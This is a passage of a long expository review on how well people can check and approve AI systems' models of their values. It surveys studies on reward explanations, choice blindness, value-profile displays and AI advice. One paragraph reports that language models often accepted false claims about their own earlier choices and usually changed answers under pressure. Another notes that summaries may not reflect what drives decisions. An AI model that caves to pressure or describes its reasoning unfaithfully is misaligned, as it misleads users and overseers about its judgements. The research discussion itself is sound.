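This assumes that the observer reasons perfectly. A perfect observer of Huang and colleagues' car would need only one example, since each set of weights they considered produces a slightly different path. People can't see such small differences, so the researchers built several models of an imperfect observer. In some, the observer rules out weights whose best path would look clearly different from the one she saw, while in others she only considers them less likely. The models also differ in whether she compares paths by their scores, by physical distance, or by general strategy, such as merging ahead of another car rather than behind it.

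Huang and colleagues tested which model produced the best examples by recruiting 191 online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and keeping the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person watched examples chosen by one method, then predicted which of four paths the car would take in six new situations and rated their confidence. The best model assumed that people compare paths by physical distance and rule out those that look too different. People who saw its examples did significantly better than those who saw the single example chosen for a perfect observer (p = 0.025, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 40 studies). They did not do significantly better than people who saw eight random situations (p = 0.23).

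Whether people had seen every strategy mattered more than how many examples they had seen, which was almost unrelated to how well they did. People who had seen the car merge ahead of another car, but never behind one, tended to assume that it always merged ahead. They did worse on the merging-behind test than people who had seen no merging. When Huang and colleagues added examples to cover the missing strategies, their method did beat random examples, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.049) and they did not correct for multiple comparisons.

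Accurate examples can leave someone with a less accurate picture of a system than no examples would. A commuter who sees five journeys on which the system chose the safe road may conclude that it always chooses it. She also needs to see a journey on which it would choose the fast one.

### Questions that show what the system already knows

People can also infer what a system has learned from the questions it asks. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, give the example of a robot that puts away dishes and has learned where to stack them but not how high to carry them. The question that would teach it most might ask whether the person prefers that it carry the dishes low and stack them, or carry them high and leave them scattered. The robot would learn about height from the answer, but the person would reasonably think that it hadn't learned to stack dishes.

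A question designed only to show what the robot has learned would offer two movements that both stack the dishes at varying heights. The person answering would see that only the height was in doubt, but if both movements had the same average height, her answer would teach the robot nothing. A better question would offer two movements that both stack the dishes correctly, one staying low throughout and the other starting high and coming down.

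To find such questions, the robot works out what it would do on average, given everything it currently believes about her preferences, and how much each feature would vary. It assumes that she interprets its questions in a simple way. If a feature is the same in both options, she thinks it is settled, and if it differs, she thinks the robot is unsure. The robot then chooses the question with the highest value of

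information gained from her answer + λ × her belief in what the robot has actually learned

The parameter λ (lambda) sets how much weight the robot gives to revealing what it knows when it chooses questions. At zero, it chooses questions only to learn. Habibian and colleagues prove that, if the user's preferences are fixed and her answers consistent, the questions come to serve only to reveal what the robot knows over time, because it has less and less left to learn. Yuan and colleagues (2022) studied a similar exchange in a cooperative game, in which robots explain their decisions while inferring the user's values.

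In an online survey, 50 people watched videos of revealing questions about three preferences and correctly judged which preferences the robot was unsure about. Habibian and colleagues then had 10 people teach a real robot arm three tasks. They found questions designed to be both informative and revealing easier to answer, and more revealing, than purely informative ones. They saw no significant difference in how well the robot had learned their preferences.

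With another 10 people, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve purely informative questions, participants were unsure whether it had learned any part of the task, including the parts it had learned. After twelve combined questions, they recognised that it had learned where to put the cup but not which cup to pick up.

These results are promising, but they come from small samples and measure whether people can tell what the robot is sure of. If the robot were sure but wrong, it would keep the mistaken feature the same in both options, perhaps stacking the dishes in the wrong corner each time. The person might notice this, but neither answer would let her correct it. Habibian and colleagues did let people answer "I don't know", but that doesn't mean "both are wrong".

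### Explaining a single score

An attribution shows how much each feature contributed to a particular score. Under the learned weights, route B scores 0.76, of which 0.63 comes from safety, 0.08 from speed and 0.05 from thrift. For a neural network, developers have to estimate each feature's influence. One method is to calculate the gradient, which is how fast the score would change if a feature increased slightly. An attribution doesn't show the person whether the same features would matter in another case.

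*Verification and Learning Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) presents REVEALE, a framework that uses attributions to test reward functions learned from demonstrations. In its main example, a self-driving car learns from a driver who always stops for people walking dogs. The car never sees a dog alone. It could learn to ignore dogs, to stop only for people with dogs, to stop for people or dogs, or to stop for everything, including leaves and plastic bags. All four fit the driver's behaviour, but she intends the car to stop for people or dogs.

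REVEALE tests this by having a tester choose a state s and ask the system to "explain the reward at state s". She might choose a state where the car meets a person with two dogs. The car would stop correctly, so watching it would not reveal a problem. But the explanation might show a low weight for dogs, which suggests that the car would not stop for a dog on its own. If she rejects the explanation, the system shows her explanations from other reward functions that also fit the demonstrations, and she picks the one closest to what she intended. The system then updates its reward function, and she repeats the process until the function passes all her tests.

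The method is efficient in theory. If the reward function is a weighted sum, its gradient is its list of weights, and each comparison between two random explanations halves the remaining possibilities on average. Seven comparisons would rule out 99% of them.

A different kind of attribution, the saliency map, shows how strongly each feature affects the score but not in which direction. Even a perfect saliency map of n features could fit up to 2ⁿ reward functions. In one of Mahmud and colleagues' simulations, an agent had to learn to avoid lava. Saliency maps correctly showed that lava mattered, but not whether the agent should avoid it or seek it out.

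Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE in five simulated environments. In one, the demonstrations came from roads where good mobile reception usually coincided with a bad accident record. Methods that learned only from demonstrations predicted the driver's preferences almost perfectly on familiar examples but did worse in new situations. Adding demonstrations eventually stopped helping because none covered the new situations. Feedback on explanations improved accuracy in those situations, and gradient-based explanations worked best in four of the five environments.

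No people took part, and the simulated tester always gave accurate feedback. A real tester would have to think of asking about the dogs and recognise that their weight was too low. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) gives some reason for caution. In that study, 124 non-experts were divided into four groups and watched an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, one saw bars showing the types of reward the agent expected, one saw both, and one saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

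### Measuring what people understand

Anderson and colleagues judged understanding partly by asking people how the agent made decisions. Sanneman and Shah propose four measures of how well someone understands a reward function. The person can:

- describe in her own words what the system cares about
- select the relevant features from a list and give them relative weights
- choose which of several behaviours the system would prefer
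- demonstrate what she thinks it would do

For the first two, researchers compare her features and rankings with the system's by dividing the number of items in both lists by the number in either. The commuter's system has three features and three pairwise rankings: safety over speed, safety over thrift, and speed over thrift. If she names safety, speed and scenery as features and ranks safety over speed, three of her four items match the system's. The two lists contain seven different items in total, so she scores 3/7, or about 0.43.

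Researchers score a person's demonstration by dividing its value by that of the best available behaviour, both calculated with the system's weights. Suppose she demonstrates A, worth 0.68, when the system would choose B, worth 0.76. She scores 0.68/0.76, or about 0.89. On a multiple-choice question asking her to pick between A and B, the same misunderstanding would score zero. So a claim that people understood a display "89%" means little unless we know how their understanding was measured.

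In her doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) ran an experiment to validate four measures of how closely a person's reward function matches an agent's. A factor analysis, which looks for measures that rise and fall together, found two components, one for whether the person and the agent had similar features and weights and one for whether they would behave similarly. The distinction matters for approval because someone could agree with a chart of weights and still be unable to predict the decisions that follow.

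Sanneman and Shah compared many ways of showing people a reward function in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). People understood a reward function less well when it had more features. Showing it to them directly worked well whether it was simple or complex. Abstractions, which combine several features into a broader one, were the next most effective. The success of the direct approach is somewhat surprising, because Sanneman and Shah had earlier identified problems with showing weights directly. It suggests that developers shouldn't assume that lay people need stories or examples instead of numbers.

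But these experiments aimed to teach people an agent's reward function. When a system displays a model of a person's own values, she already has a good idea of what it should contain. If the model is accurate, she can predict its decisions by asking herself what she would want, without learning anything from the display. So researchers need to include inaccurate models when they test whether people understand the display, as well as when they test approval.

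### Whether a summary describes the system

All this assumes that the display is faithful, meaning that it describes what determines the system's decisions. A chart of the weights is faithful if the system uses those weights, but a fluent summary might not be. Suppose a language model writes the commuter's summary from her chat history, while a separate reward model chooses her routes. Even if the summary described her perfectly and she was right to approve it, her approval would not show whether the reward model had learned her values.

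A system can store its model of a user's values as text that she can read and edit. It then works from the same words she approved, but it might not follow them. The language models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested rarely followed a user's values even when told to. It is also unclear whether a system's behavior depends on the charts it shows of value scores inferred from chat logs.

One way to check is to see whether people can predict the system's decisions from the summary alone:

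1. Record what the system decides in situations that didn't contribute to the summary.
2. Give some readers the summary, without the person's history, and ask them to predict those decisions.
3. Give other readers a stranger's summary and ask them to do the same.
4. Compare how often each group is right.

The stranger's summary is important because many decisions are easy to guess. Most people like roads that are safe and quick. If readers predicted 70% of decisions correctly from the commuter's summary and 68% from a stranger's, her summary would add very little.

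The situations should also make her values conflict, as the choice between C and D does. A careful reader of "safety first, then speed, then thrift" would predict D, since about 62% of the weights that fit this ranking lead to D, but the system chooses C.

The readers could be people or another language model. A language model is cheaper, and if it can predict the decisions, the summary must contain useful information. But it might use details that a lay person would miss, so its success wouldn't show that the commuter could do the same.

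Developers can also change the reward model and see whether the summary changes. If they reduce the weight on safety from 0.7 to 0.3 and the summary still reads "you would rather arrive safely than early", the summary was not describing that weight.

### Complete or readable

A summary that predicted every decision would probably be too long to read. In Sanneman and Shah's experiments, displays that gave people all or nearly all of the reward function increased their workload. When the reward function was complex, abstractions reduced workload and people rated them more favourably. Sanneman's later experiments, including some in which people did several tasks at once, again pointed to a trade-off between complete information and workload. She concludes that abstractions are a promising compromise but have to suit the task and the person.

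Sanneman and Tucker (2024) tried to measure the trade-off between understanding and workload with the information bottleneck, a mathematical method for compressing information while keeping what matters. They generated abstract explanations automatically and measured the complexity and distortion of each one. Distortion reflects how poorly someone could predict the original features from the abstraction. An earlier version of the paper, *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2023), reports experiments on two tasks, navigating a grid and collecting coloured samples. In both tasks, complexity correlated with workload, and distortion correlated with how well people understood the features. Distortion correlated with how well they understood the agent's behaviour only in the grid task.

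How much useful information an abstraction hides depends on the decision. Suppose the commuter's system combines speed and thrift into "convenience", with a weight of 0.3. C rates 0.1 on both and D rates 1.0 on both, so she loses nothing by seeing only the combined weight when she compares those routes. But suppose she must choose between a toll road, which rates 0.9 for speed and 0.2 for thrift, and an equally safe free road, which rates 0.4 and 0.9. The system scores the toll road 0.03 higher, and she couldn't have predicted this from the weight on convenience.

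A short display could therefore show a summary along with a decision that the summary doesn't determine, such as "safety first, then speed, then thrift, so I would choose C over D". The commuter agrees with that ranking but would reject the choice.

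## Whether people notice when the model is wrong

The commuter would object to route C because it takes so much of her time and money. That error is large, and she sees it next to a better alternative. Other errors are smaller, or are presented with a persuasive explanation and no alternative to compare them with. To measure how often people notice such errors, researchers usually introduce them deliberately.

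### Twenty people judge what an AI made of their chats

In a month-long study by Yun and colleagues, 20 people chatted with a bot called Day, which was told to talk like a good friend but given no instructions about values. The participants, all in their twenties and recruited through personal and professional networks, sent it an average of 159 messages each. The researchers showed them three things that a language model had made for them: a graph of topics, answers written in their name, and a chart of their values. The participants also filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire, so the researchers could compare the AI's inferences with people's own answers.

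Participants saw the graph first. The language model had picked out about 110 topics per person, placed each near an area of life such as work or leisure, and coloured it by how positively the person had talked about it. Participants could click on a topic to see the messages it came from. Afterwards, 18 of the 20 agreed that the graph accurately represented their values, and the average rating was 3.95 out of 5.

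This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the graph mainly shows what someone talked about. She can check that against her memory of the conversations without considering what she values. One participant said that if she kept telling the bot about her job, its impression of her would be based only on her job. The figure also covers only graphs made from people's own chats. A stranger's graph would have been too easy to reject because its topics would be unfamiliar. A better test would keep a person's own topics but change how much each one appeared to matter to her.

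The second task did include wrong versions. Each participant read four unlabelled answers to each of five questions and rated them from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The AI wrote one answer from the participant's chats, one from their questionnaire scores, one from random values and one from what it inferred was the opposite of their views. Two questions were the same for everyone, one about wealth and one about whether a thriving society depends more on community or on individual freedom. The other three were ones the participant would ask a potential friend, such as "What does love mean to you?"

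| What the AI worked from | Personal questions | Wealth | Community or freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her chats | 4.83 | 4.80 | 4.95 |
| Her questionnaire scores | 4.62 | 4.85 | 4.50 |
| Random values | 3.70 | 3.55 | 3.35 |
| The opposite of her views | 2.27 | 2.85 | 3.10 |

People clearly preferred the answers based on their own chats or scores, and on personal questions they mostly rejected the opposite answers. But they didn't firmly reject the answers based on random values, which averaged 3.70 on a scale where 3 means "a little like me". On the question about community and freedom, the opposite answers were rated only slightly lower than the random ones, probably because most people care about both. One participant rated both a chat-based answer and its opposite 6, explaining that they didn't contradict each other.

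The ratings also mix two judgements. Yun and colleagues asked whether an answer sounded like the participant, which covers both the opinion and how it was expressed, and they acknowledge that a response could match a participant's tone while misrepresenting her position. In one example they print, the opposite answer says "I would posit" and continues in stiff, formal prose, while the other three begin with "Hmm" or "Honestly". A participant could have rejected it without considering what it said about community. One woman said that references to national parks and her fear of heights made an answer feel personal, but the AI could have got those details right and still been wrong about her priorities.

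In the last task, participants compared pairs of charts showing the strength of 19 values, without knowing where each chart came from. When one chart came from their own questionnaire and the other from the AI's reading of their chats, 15 of the 20 (75%) said the questionnaire chart represented them better. If everyone had guessed, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. So people can probably tell the two apart, but with only 20 participants, the true share who prefer the questionnaire chart could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

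The five who chose the AI's chart may not have got anything wrong. One realised that she had misread some of the questions. Another thought that she had avoided strong answers on the questionnaire and would be more opinionated if she took it again. If they were right, the AI's chart may have been the better one. The other 15 picked the chart made from their own answers, so they may only have shown that they describe themselves consistently.

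The two charts differed a good deal. The AI had made its chart by predicting each person's answers to the questionnaire. On average, its predictions matched the person's answers exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Two people picking numbers from 1 to 6 at random would match 16.7% of the time and come within one point 44.4% of the time. A guesser who knew that most people rate most values highly would do better than random.

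### When the AI gives a reason

After the comparison, participants could read the AI's prediction and its reasoning for every item. The screen put the prediction next to their own answer and marked the two as similar or different, so at this stage they only had to decide which was right and didn't have to find the errors themselves.

They often stood by their own answers, especially when the AI had exaggerated. One man had a habit of provoking the chatbot, and the AI inferred that he wanted power over people. It scored him 5 where he had given himself 2. He said he was just curious. The AI scored a woman 6 on avoiding shame because she had said she existed "as if I'm embarrassed to exist". She had answered 3, and explained that she didn't really care what other people thought. Another man had rated being wealthy at 5, but the AI gave him a 2, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap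 kebab for lunch. He laughed and called the argument "super forced".

In other disagreements of the same size, participants sided with the AI. Asked how important it was that the country be secure and stable, one participant had answered 5, but the AI predicted 2 and explained, in his voice, that this was "not really something I think about". He read this and said, "Wait, this one is really true." The subject had never come up in his chats. Yun and colleagues treat this as a case of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output.

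The AI's reason doesn't support its answer. People can value things they rarely think about. De Font-Reaulx's example is his preference for a bedroom without scorpions. Similarly, someone in a stable country may have little reason to think about stability, but might care about it enormously if it were threatened. The participant seems to have recognised a true statement about his thoughts and accepted it as a statement about his values.

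Not every change of mind should count as a mistake. One woman had rated caring for nature at 5, and the AI gave her a 2. She still said she cared about nature a lot, but thought the AI had a fair point because she wasn't doing much about it. Another participant realised from the AI's explanations that he had misunderstood some of the questions.

To tell good reasons from merely persuasive ones, researchers could write equally fluent reasons for predictions they know are wrong and see whether people accept these reasons as readily.

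### Descriptions that fit almost everyone

People can also approve a description that contains nothing specific to them. In 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test. A week later, he handed each student a sketch supposedly based on their answers and asked them to rate its accuracy from 0 to 5. The average rating was 4.26. Forer then revealed that everyone had received the same 13 statements, most of which he had taken from an astrology book. He described the demonstration in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), and psychologists now call the tendency to accept such descriptions the Barnum effect.

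One of Forer's statements was "Security is one of your major goals in life." If a system put that sentence in a summary of someone's values, she would probably approve it, and she might be right to, since security is a major goal for most people. Forer's students were wrong to think that the sketch described them in particular and that the test had therefore worked.

If a statement is true of 90% of people, a system that has learned nothing about its users can show it to all of them, and 90% will honestly approve it. Descriptions of values are especially prone to this because, as Schwartz points out, nearly everyone thinks most of the basic values are good. "You would rather arrive safely than early" is nearly a Barnum statement. The commuter would reveal more about herself by approving "You would drive fifteen minutes longer to avoid one blind bend," because many people wouldn't approve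 it.

The same effect may have raised the scores of the random answers in Yun and colleagues' study. Some participants said they gave these answers middling scores because the answers were nice or general, and one thought such an answer could "encompass any kind of value". The comparison with Forer isn't exact, because the AI's answers were based on randomly chosen values and weren't meant to be vague. But a language model that writes agreeable, moderate prose by default could easily produce Barnum statements without anyone intending it.

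The AI's questionnaire predictions show how a generic guess can look like knowledge of a person. For freedom to develop one's own ideas, 74.6% of its predictions were within one point of the person's answer and 98.4% were within two. Yet the weighted kappa for that value was only 0.01. Weighted kappa measures how far two sets of ratings agree beyond chance, counting large disagreements more heavily, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Presumably almost everyone rated this value highly and the AI predicted that they would, so its predictions were usually close but didn't distinguish between people. For humility, only 58.7% of its predictions were within one point, but the kappa was 0.48, the highest of the 19 values.

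To rule out the Barnum effect, researchers could show each person five profiles, one written about her and four about other participants, and ask her to pick out her own. Someone guessing would be right 20% of the time. The profiles would have to leave out details such as job titles and hobbies, because she could recognise her own from those alone.

### Choice blindness

So far, people have been judging what a system inferred about them. Experiments on choice blindness suggest that people often don't notice even when a system misreports something they told it directly a few seconds earlier.

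Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 online workers each read 20 pairs of AI responses and pick the better response in each pair, as raters do when developers train a reward model. After six of the pairs, the next page showed the response the person had chosen and asked why it was better. After four others, the page asked the same question but showed the response the person had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." The other response in the pair was no longer on the screen.

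Participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. It mentioned that Venus shines like a bright star in the morning. After the swap, the participant praised the rejected response, which said that Lucifer was a planet, for being "specific and accurate".

The true rate of noticing was probably higher than 9%, because Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person explicitly wrote that this was not the response they had chosen. Someone who felt uneasy but carried on counted as not noticing. In a questionnaire after the task, nine participants who had never objected described the swap. Together with the 11 who had objected at least once, this means 40% of participants showed some awareness. But unspoken suspicion doesn't help a developer, because a system can't respond to an objection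 that nobody makes.

In the first choice blindness experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed people photographs of two faces and asked which they found more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. According to Wu, people noticed 13% of the swaps at the time. Lars Hall and colleagues (2012) did something similar with moral attitudes. People marked how far they agreed with statements on a paper survey, which was rigged to reverse the meaning of some statements afterwards. They then read these statements aloud and explained their position. Wu reports that they noticed between a third and a half of the reversals.

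There are good reasons to expect people to check their own values better than Wu's participants checked their choices. The participants had no stake in the responses and had never seen them before. Many of the choices must also have been close, since participants agreed with the existing ratings of the same pairs only 56.1% of the time. Some pairs may have looked alike, because Wu excluded only those whose texts were almost identical. The commuter, by contrast, has cared about safety for years and can compare a description of her values with many memories besides her last click.

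The higher detection rate for moral attitudes fits this explanation, but it isn't reassuring. These were statements about right and wrong, the researchers had turned them into their opposites, and people had answered them only minutes earlier. Even so, at least half of the reversals got through. (The effects can outlast the experiment: Wu cites a study in which reversing people's political answers shifted their voting intentions.)

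This seems to conflict with Yun and colleagues' study, where participants generally found the opposite answers easy to identify. The way the items were presented may explain the difference. Yun and colleagues put each opposite answer next to three others, told participants nothing about where it came from, and asked how well it fitted. In the choice blindness experiments, people saw one item, believed it was a record of what they had said, and had to defend it. Trying to explain a choice makes people look for reasons in its favour.

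If this is right, the wording of a display could matter a great deal. A commuter who reads "You told us that safety comes first" may treat the statement as a record, while "We think safety comes first for you, but we may be wrong" encourages her to check it. The first wording is especially risky when the system has inferred the ranking and she never stated it. Showing her two rankings and asking which is hers would also help.

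An AI could check the commuter's profile for her, but it would need a reliable record of what she said and would have to stick to that record when another system disputes it. Wu gave 15 language models the same kind of comparison and then calmly told them that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. But the models could still see their first answer, so many may have looked it up. When the first answer contained a choice but no reasoning, one model, DeepSeek-R1, went from accepting 1.5% of the false claims to accepting 51.7%. Most models also gave way to pressure. When told that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider, the typical model switched 91.4% of the time. Newer models may be less easily swayed.

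### Agreeing with the decision and missing the reason

Someone can approve a system's decisions without noticing that the reasons behind them aren't hers, like the patient whose assistant might have learned only that she likes family doctors. In everyday use, people see recommendations far more often than lists of weights, so it matters whether they pay attention to the reasons.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested this with 121 people in the United States and Britain. Participants filled in a short version of the values questionnaire and then read eight everyday dilemmas. In one, a person is exhausted and has a major presentation to prepare, but their best friend, Maya, has invited them to her 30th birthday party and is anxious about it. Three AI advisors replied to each dilemma, and participants chose the one they would want to ask about a similar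 decision.

The researchers tailored the advisors to each participant. If a participant scored higher on benevolence than on achievement, the researchers assumed her values favoured going to the party. The three advisors argued as follows. The last column shows how often participants chose each kind of advisor across all eight dilemmas.

| What matches the participant's values | Advice | Reason | Chosen |
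|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and reason | Go to the party | Maya needs a friend beside her | 31% |
| Advice only | Go to the party | It shows that you can perform under pressure | 29% |
| Reason only | Stay at home | You would be too drained to be warm or present | 40% |

The third advisor, which matched only the participant's reason, was more popular than the other two by 8.3 and 10.1 percentage points, and both differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006 and p = 0.002). The first two advisors both gave the recommendation that the participant's values favoured, and it made no detectable difference whether the reason was also hers (p = 0.54). These results don't fit people caring only about the recommendation, which would have made the third advisor the least popular, or only about the reason, which would have made the first and third equally popular and the second the least popular.

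That last result is the most relevant to approval, because it suggests that people who like a system's conclusion may not mind much how the system reached it, or may not notice. Park and colleagues' preliminary tests suggest that people may not notice. In these tests, 42 other people read single replies and said which of two values each one emphasised, and they were right about nine times out of ten. But when they saw two replies that recommended the same thing for different reasons, they rated the difference between the reasons at only 3.02 on a scale from 1 ("same reason") to 5 ("clearly different reasons"). So people can usually identify the value behind a piece of advice when asked, but they are less likely to find a change in values striking when the advice stays the same.

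The popularity of the third advisor is harder to explain. Park and colleagues suggest that people may go to an advisor for an alternative they hadn't considered, and prefer one grounded in what they care about. A less flattering possibility is that some people welcome an unselfish reason to do the more self-interested thing. The participants leaned towards caring for others over personal success, and the preference was stronger in dilemmas that set those two against each other, so the third advisor was offering many of them such a reason. In another dilemma, it would tell them to take a well-paid job at a company with questionable ethics because they could improve the company from the inside.

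The third advisor may also have often recommended what participants wanted to do anyway. Park and colleagues didn't ask what they would do in each dilemma, but inferred it from which of two values had the higher score. A person can value benevolence more than achievement in general and still stay at home on this particular weekend. The study also asked participants to choose whom to ask for advice, not to say whether an advisor represented them.

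Participants then considered using the same advisors for new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job candidates, without seeing what the advisors would say. They no longer preferred the third advisor, or clearly favoured either of the others. The more control the task gave the AI, the more often participants turned all three down. They did so in 12% of cases when they would only consult the advisor, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The drafting tasks involved different situations, but the 12% and 38% figures come from the same six tasks, so the 26-point rise probably reflects the AI's greater control.

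People with stronger priorities turned down drafts more often. Park and colleagues divided participants into three groups by how far apart their scores were on the competing values. The group with the widest gaps turned down a draft 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the group with the narrowest. The analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but it suggests that the people whose values a system could most easily learn may be the least willing to let it use those values.

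### What an approval is worth

How much an approval tells a developer depends on how many models were wrong to begin with and how often people reject the wrong ones and the right ones. Suppose that 30 models in every 100 are wrong. People reject half of the wrong ones, which leaves 15, and 10% of the 70 right ones, which leaves 63. They approve 78 models in total, of which 15 are wrong, or about 19%. In general,

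share of approved models that are wrong = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

where e is the share of all models that are wrong, d is the share of wrong models that people reject, and f is the share of right models that they reject. If d and f are equal, they cancel out and the answer is just e, which is 30% here.

In the same example, the developer learns more from a rejection than from an approval. People reject 15 wrong models and 7 right ones, so a rejection raises the chance that a model is wrong from 30% to 68%. An approval lowers that chance only to 19%. The difference arises because people don't often reject a right model but approve half of the wrong ones.

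Yun and colleagues' ratings give a rough idea of realistic values for d and f. Suppose that a rating of 4 or more counts as approval, that the ratings follow a bell curve with the averages and spreads the researchers report, and that answers based on a person's chats are right. On the personal questions, people would then reject about 14% of the right answers, 44% of the random ones and 82% of the opposite ones. If 30% of models are wrong, this gives:

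| Kind of wrong model | Wrong models rejected | Right models rejected | Wrong among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite of the person | 82% | 14% | 8% |
| Random values | 44% | 14% | 22% |
| Rejected no more often than right ones | 14% | 14% | 30% |

These figures are illustrative. They are probably optimistic for a system that shows one answer at a time, because the participants could compare four. If people noticed errors as rarely as Wu's participants noticed swaps, they would reject only 9% of the wrong models. Even if they never rejected a correct model, about 28% of the approved models would be wrong.

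The kind of error therefore matters at least as much as the number of errors. People are fairly good at rejecting a model that flatly contradicts them, if they see it as something to judge rather than a record of their own words. They also tend to object when the model takes something true about them too far, as it did with the man who liked provoking the chatbot. They are less reliable when the model is vague enough to suit anyone, when it treats their silence on a subject as indifference and explains this fluently, or when it reaches a decision they like through values they don't share. They may also miss moderate errors in how much each value counts, such as the commuter's system learning 0.7 for safety when it should have learned 0.5. The studies here didn't plant errors of that kind.

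Approval therefore changes the mix of errors as well as their number. Suppose that 10 of the 30 wrong models are opposites and the other 20 contain subtler mistakes, and that people reject nine of the opposites but only four of the others. They approve 17 wrong models along with 63 right ones, so 21% of the approved models are wrong, and 16 of those 17 contain subtle mistakes. Showing the same people the same display again would probably not help much, because the errors they missed would still be hard to see.

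The developer may not see them either. Wu trained reward models on human comparisons after deliberately reversing some of the labels. With 10% of the labels reversed, the models' accuracy on new comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but the gap between the scores they gave to better and worse responses was already shrinking. The gap halved in a small model when about 16% of the labels were reversed, and in a larger one at about 33%. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of comparisons almost destroyed what the models had learned, while reversing the 30% that were most clear-cut left it largely intact.

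To find out how much approvals show, a developer should therefore plant errors that people tend to miss. For the commuter's system, that could mean showing some users their own profile with two neighbouring values swapped, or with the weight on safety moved from 0.5 to 0.7 and a sample route that matches the new weight. The developer would compare how often users reject the altered and unaltered profiles. If users reject every opposite profile but none of these altered ones, their approval can show that the system hasn't got their values backwards, but not whether it would choose A or B.

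## How being shown the model can change the person's values

A developer who plants errors in people's profiles assumes that their values stay the same while they read. If reading "safety comes first for you" makes a commuter care more about safety, she may approve a profile that was wrong when she opened it. Her approval would be sincere, and the profile might be accurate by then, but her approval wouldn't show that the system had learned her values correctly.

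Suppose her weight on safety is 0.5 and the system has learned 0.7. Each time she reviews her profile, her weight moves a quarter of the way towards the system's estimate, and the estimate moves a quarter of the way towards her weight as the system learns from her choices. After one round they are at 0.55 and 0.65, and eventually they meet at 0.6. If her other weights move in the same way, she now narrowly prefers route B to route A, though she preferred A at the start. The developer sees only that the system's predictions keep improving and that she agrees with it more and more. Checking the model against her later choices wouldn't expose the problem, because those choices have changed too.

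Real people may move much less than this, or not at all.

### Random assessments presented as an AI's findings

In the most direct test, *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) gave people a randomly assigned statement of what mattered to them and said an AI had worked it out. The participants, US residents recruited online, decided which of two patients should receive a donor kidney. One patient would live longer with the transplant, and the other had more dependent children.

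In the first study, 91 people made ten choices, read an assessment of their values, then made the same ten choices in a new order. One group read that they cared a lot about life expectancy, and the other read that they cared a lot about dependents. Neither group's choices shifted detectably towards what it had read (p = 0.30 and p = 0.54). Chan and colleagues suggest that people had settled on a rule during the first ten choices. The wording was also mild, since someone can care a lot about both.

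In the second study, with 322 people, the researchers moved the assessment to before the choices and made it comparative by stating which of the two considerations the person cared about more. They also asked some participants whether they agreed with it. In the third study, with 369 people, some participants read that the assessment came from "expert psychologists" instead of an AI. The table shows how often each group chose the patient with the longer life expectancy.

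| Assessment | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Life expectancy first, from an AI | 56% | 45% |
| Life expectancy first, from an AI, then asked whether they agreed | 56% | – |
| Life expectancy first, from psychologists | – | 60% |
| Dependents first, from an AI | 40% | 42% |
| Dependents first, from an AI, then asked whether they agreed | 49% | – |
| Dependents first, from psychologists | – | 42% |

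In the second study, telling people that they put life expectancy first seems to have moved them by about 11 percentage points, but the evidence is modest (p = 0.056 and p = 0.057, from tests for a shift in one direction only). Telling them that they put dependents first had no detectable effect. In the third study, the AI's life-expectancy assessment had a smaller effect that could easily be chance (p = 0.15), while the same assessment from psychologists had a clear effect (p < 0.001). The difference between the two sources was significant (p = 0.01), though the word "expert" may have caused it. The assessments about dependents again had no detectable effect.

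In studies by Chan and colleagues, a false assessment influenced people's choices, but in only one direction, and more reliably when it came from supposed experts than from an AI. The studies took place before most people had used a chatbot, so an AI's assessment may have more or less influence now.

In an exploratory analysis of the second study, 95 of the 134 people who were asked agreed with an assessment of their values that Chan and colleagues had assigned at random. Because of the random assignment, the two groups should have contained similar mixes of people. Yet 73% of one group agreed that they put life expectancy first, and 69% of the other agreed that they put dependents first. These add up to 142%, which suggests that at least roughly 42% of participants would have agreed with whichever assessment they received.

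Even so, agreement predicted what people did next. Among people told that they put life expectancy first, those who agreed chose the patient expected to live longer 69% of the time, compared with 19% for those who disagreed. Among people told that they put dependents first, those who agreed chose that patient 34% of the time, compared with 81% for those who disagreed. Perhaps many participants knew their priorities and rejected assessments that didn't fit. But agreeing may itself have shaped the choices, because someone who has just said they put life expectancy first has a reason to act accordingly. Nobody had recorded these participants' priorities beforehand, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

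The counts also contain an error. The 49 people who agreed with the life-expectancy assessment and the 18 who disagreed add up to 67, but Chan and colleagues give the group's size as 60. The subgroup averages reproduce the group's overall average of 56%, so the mistake may be only in the counts, but the estimate of 42% is still rough.

### False records of people's own answers

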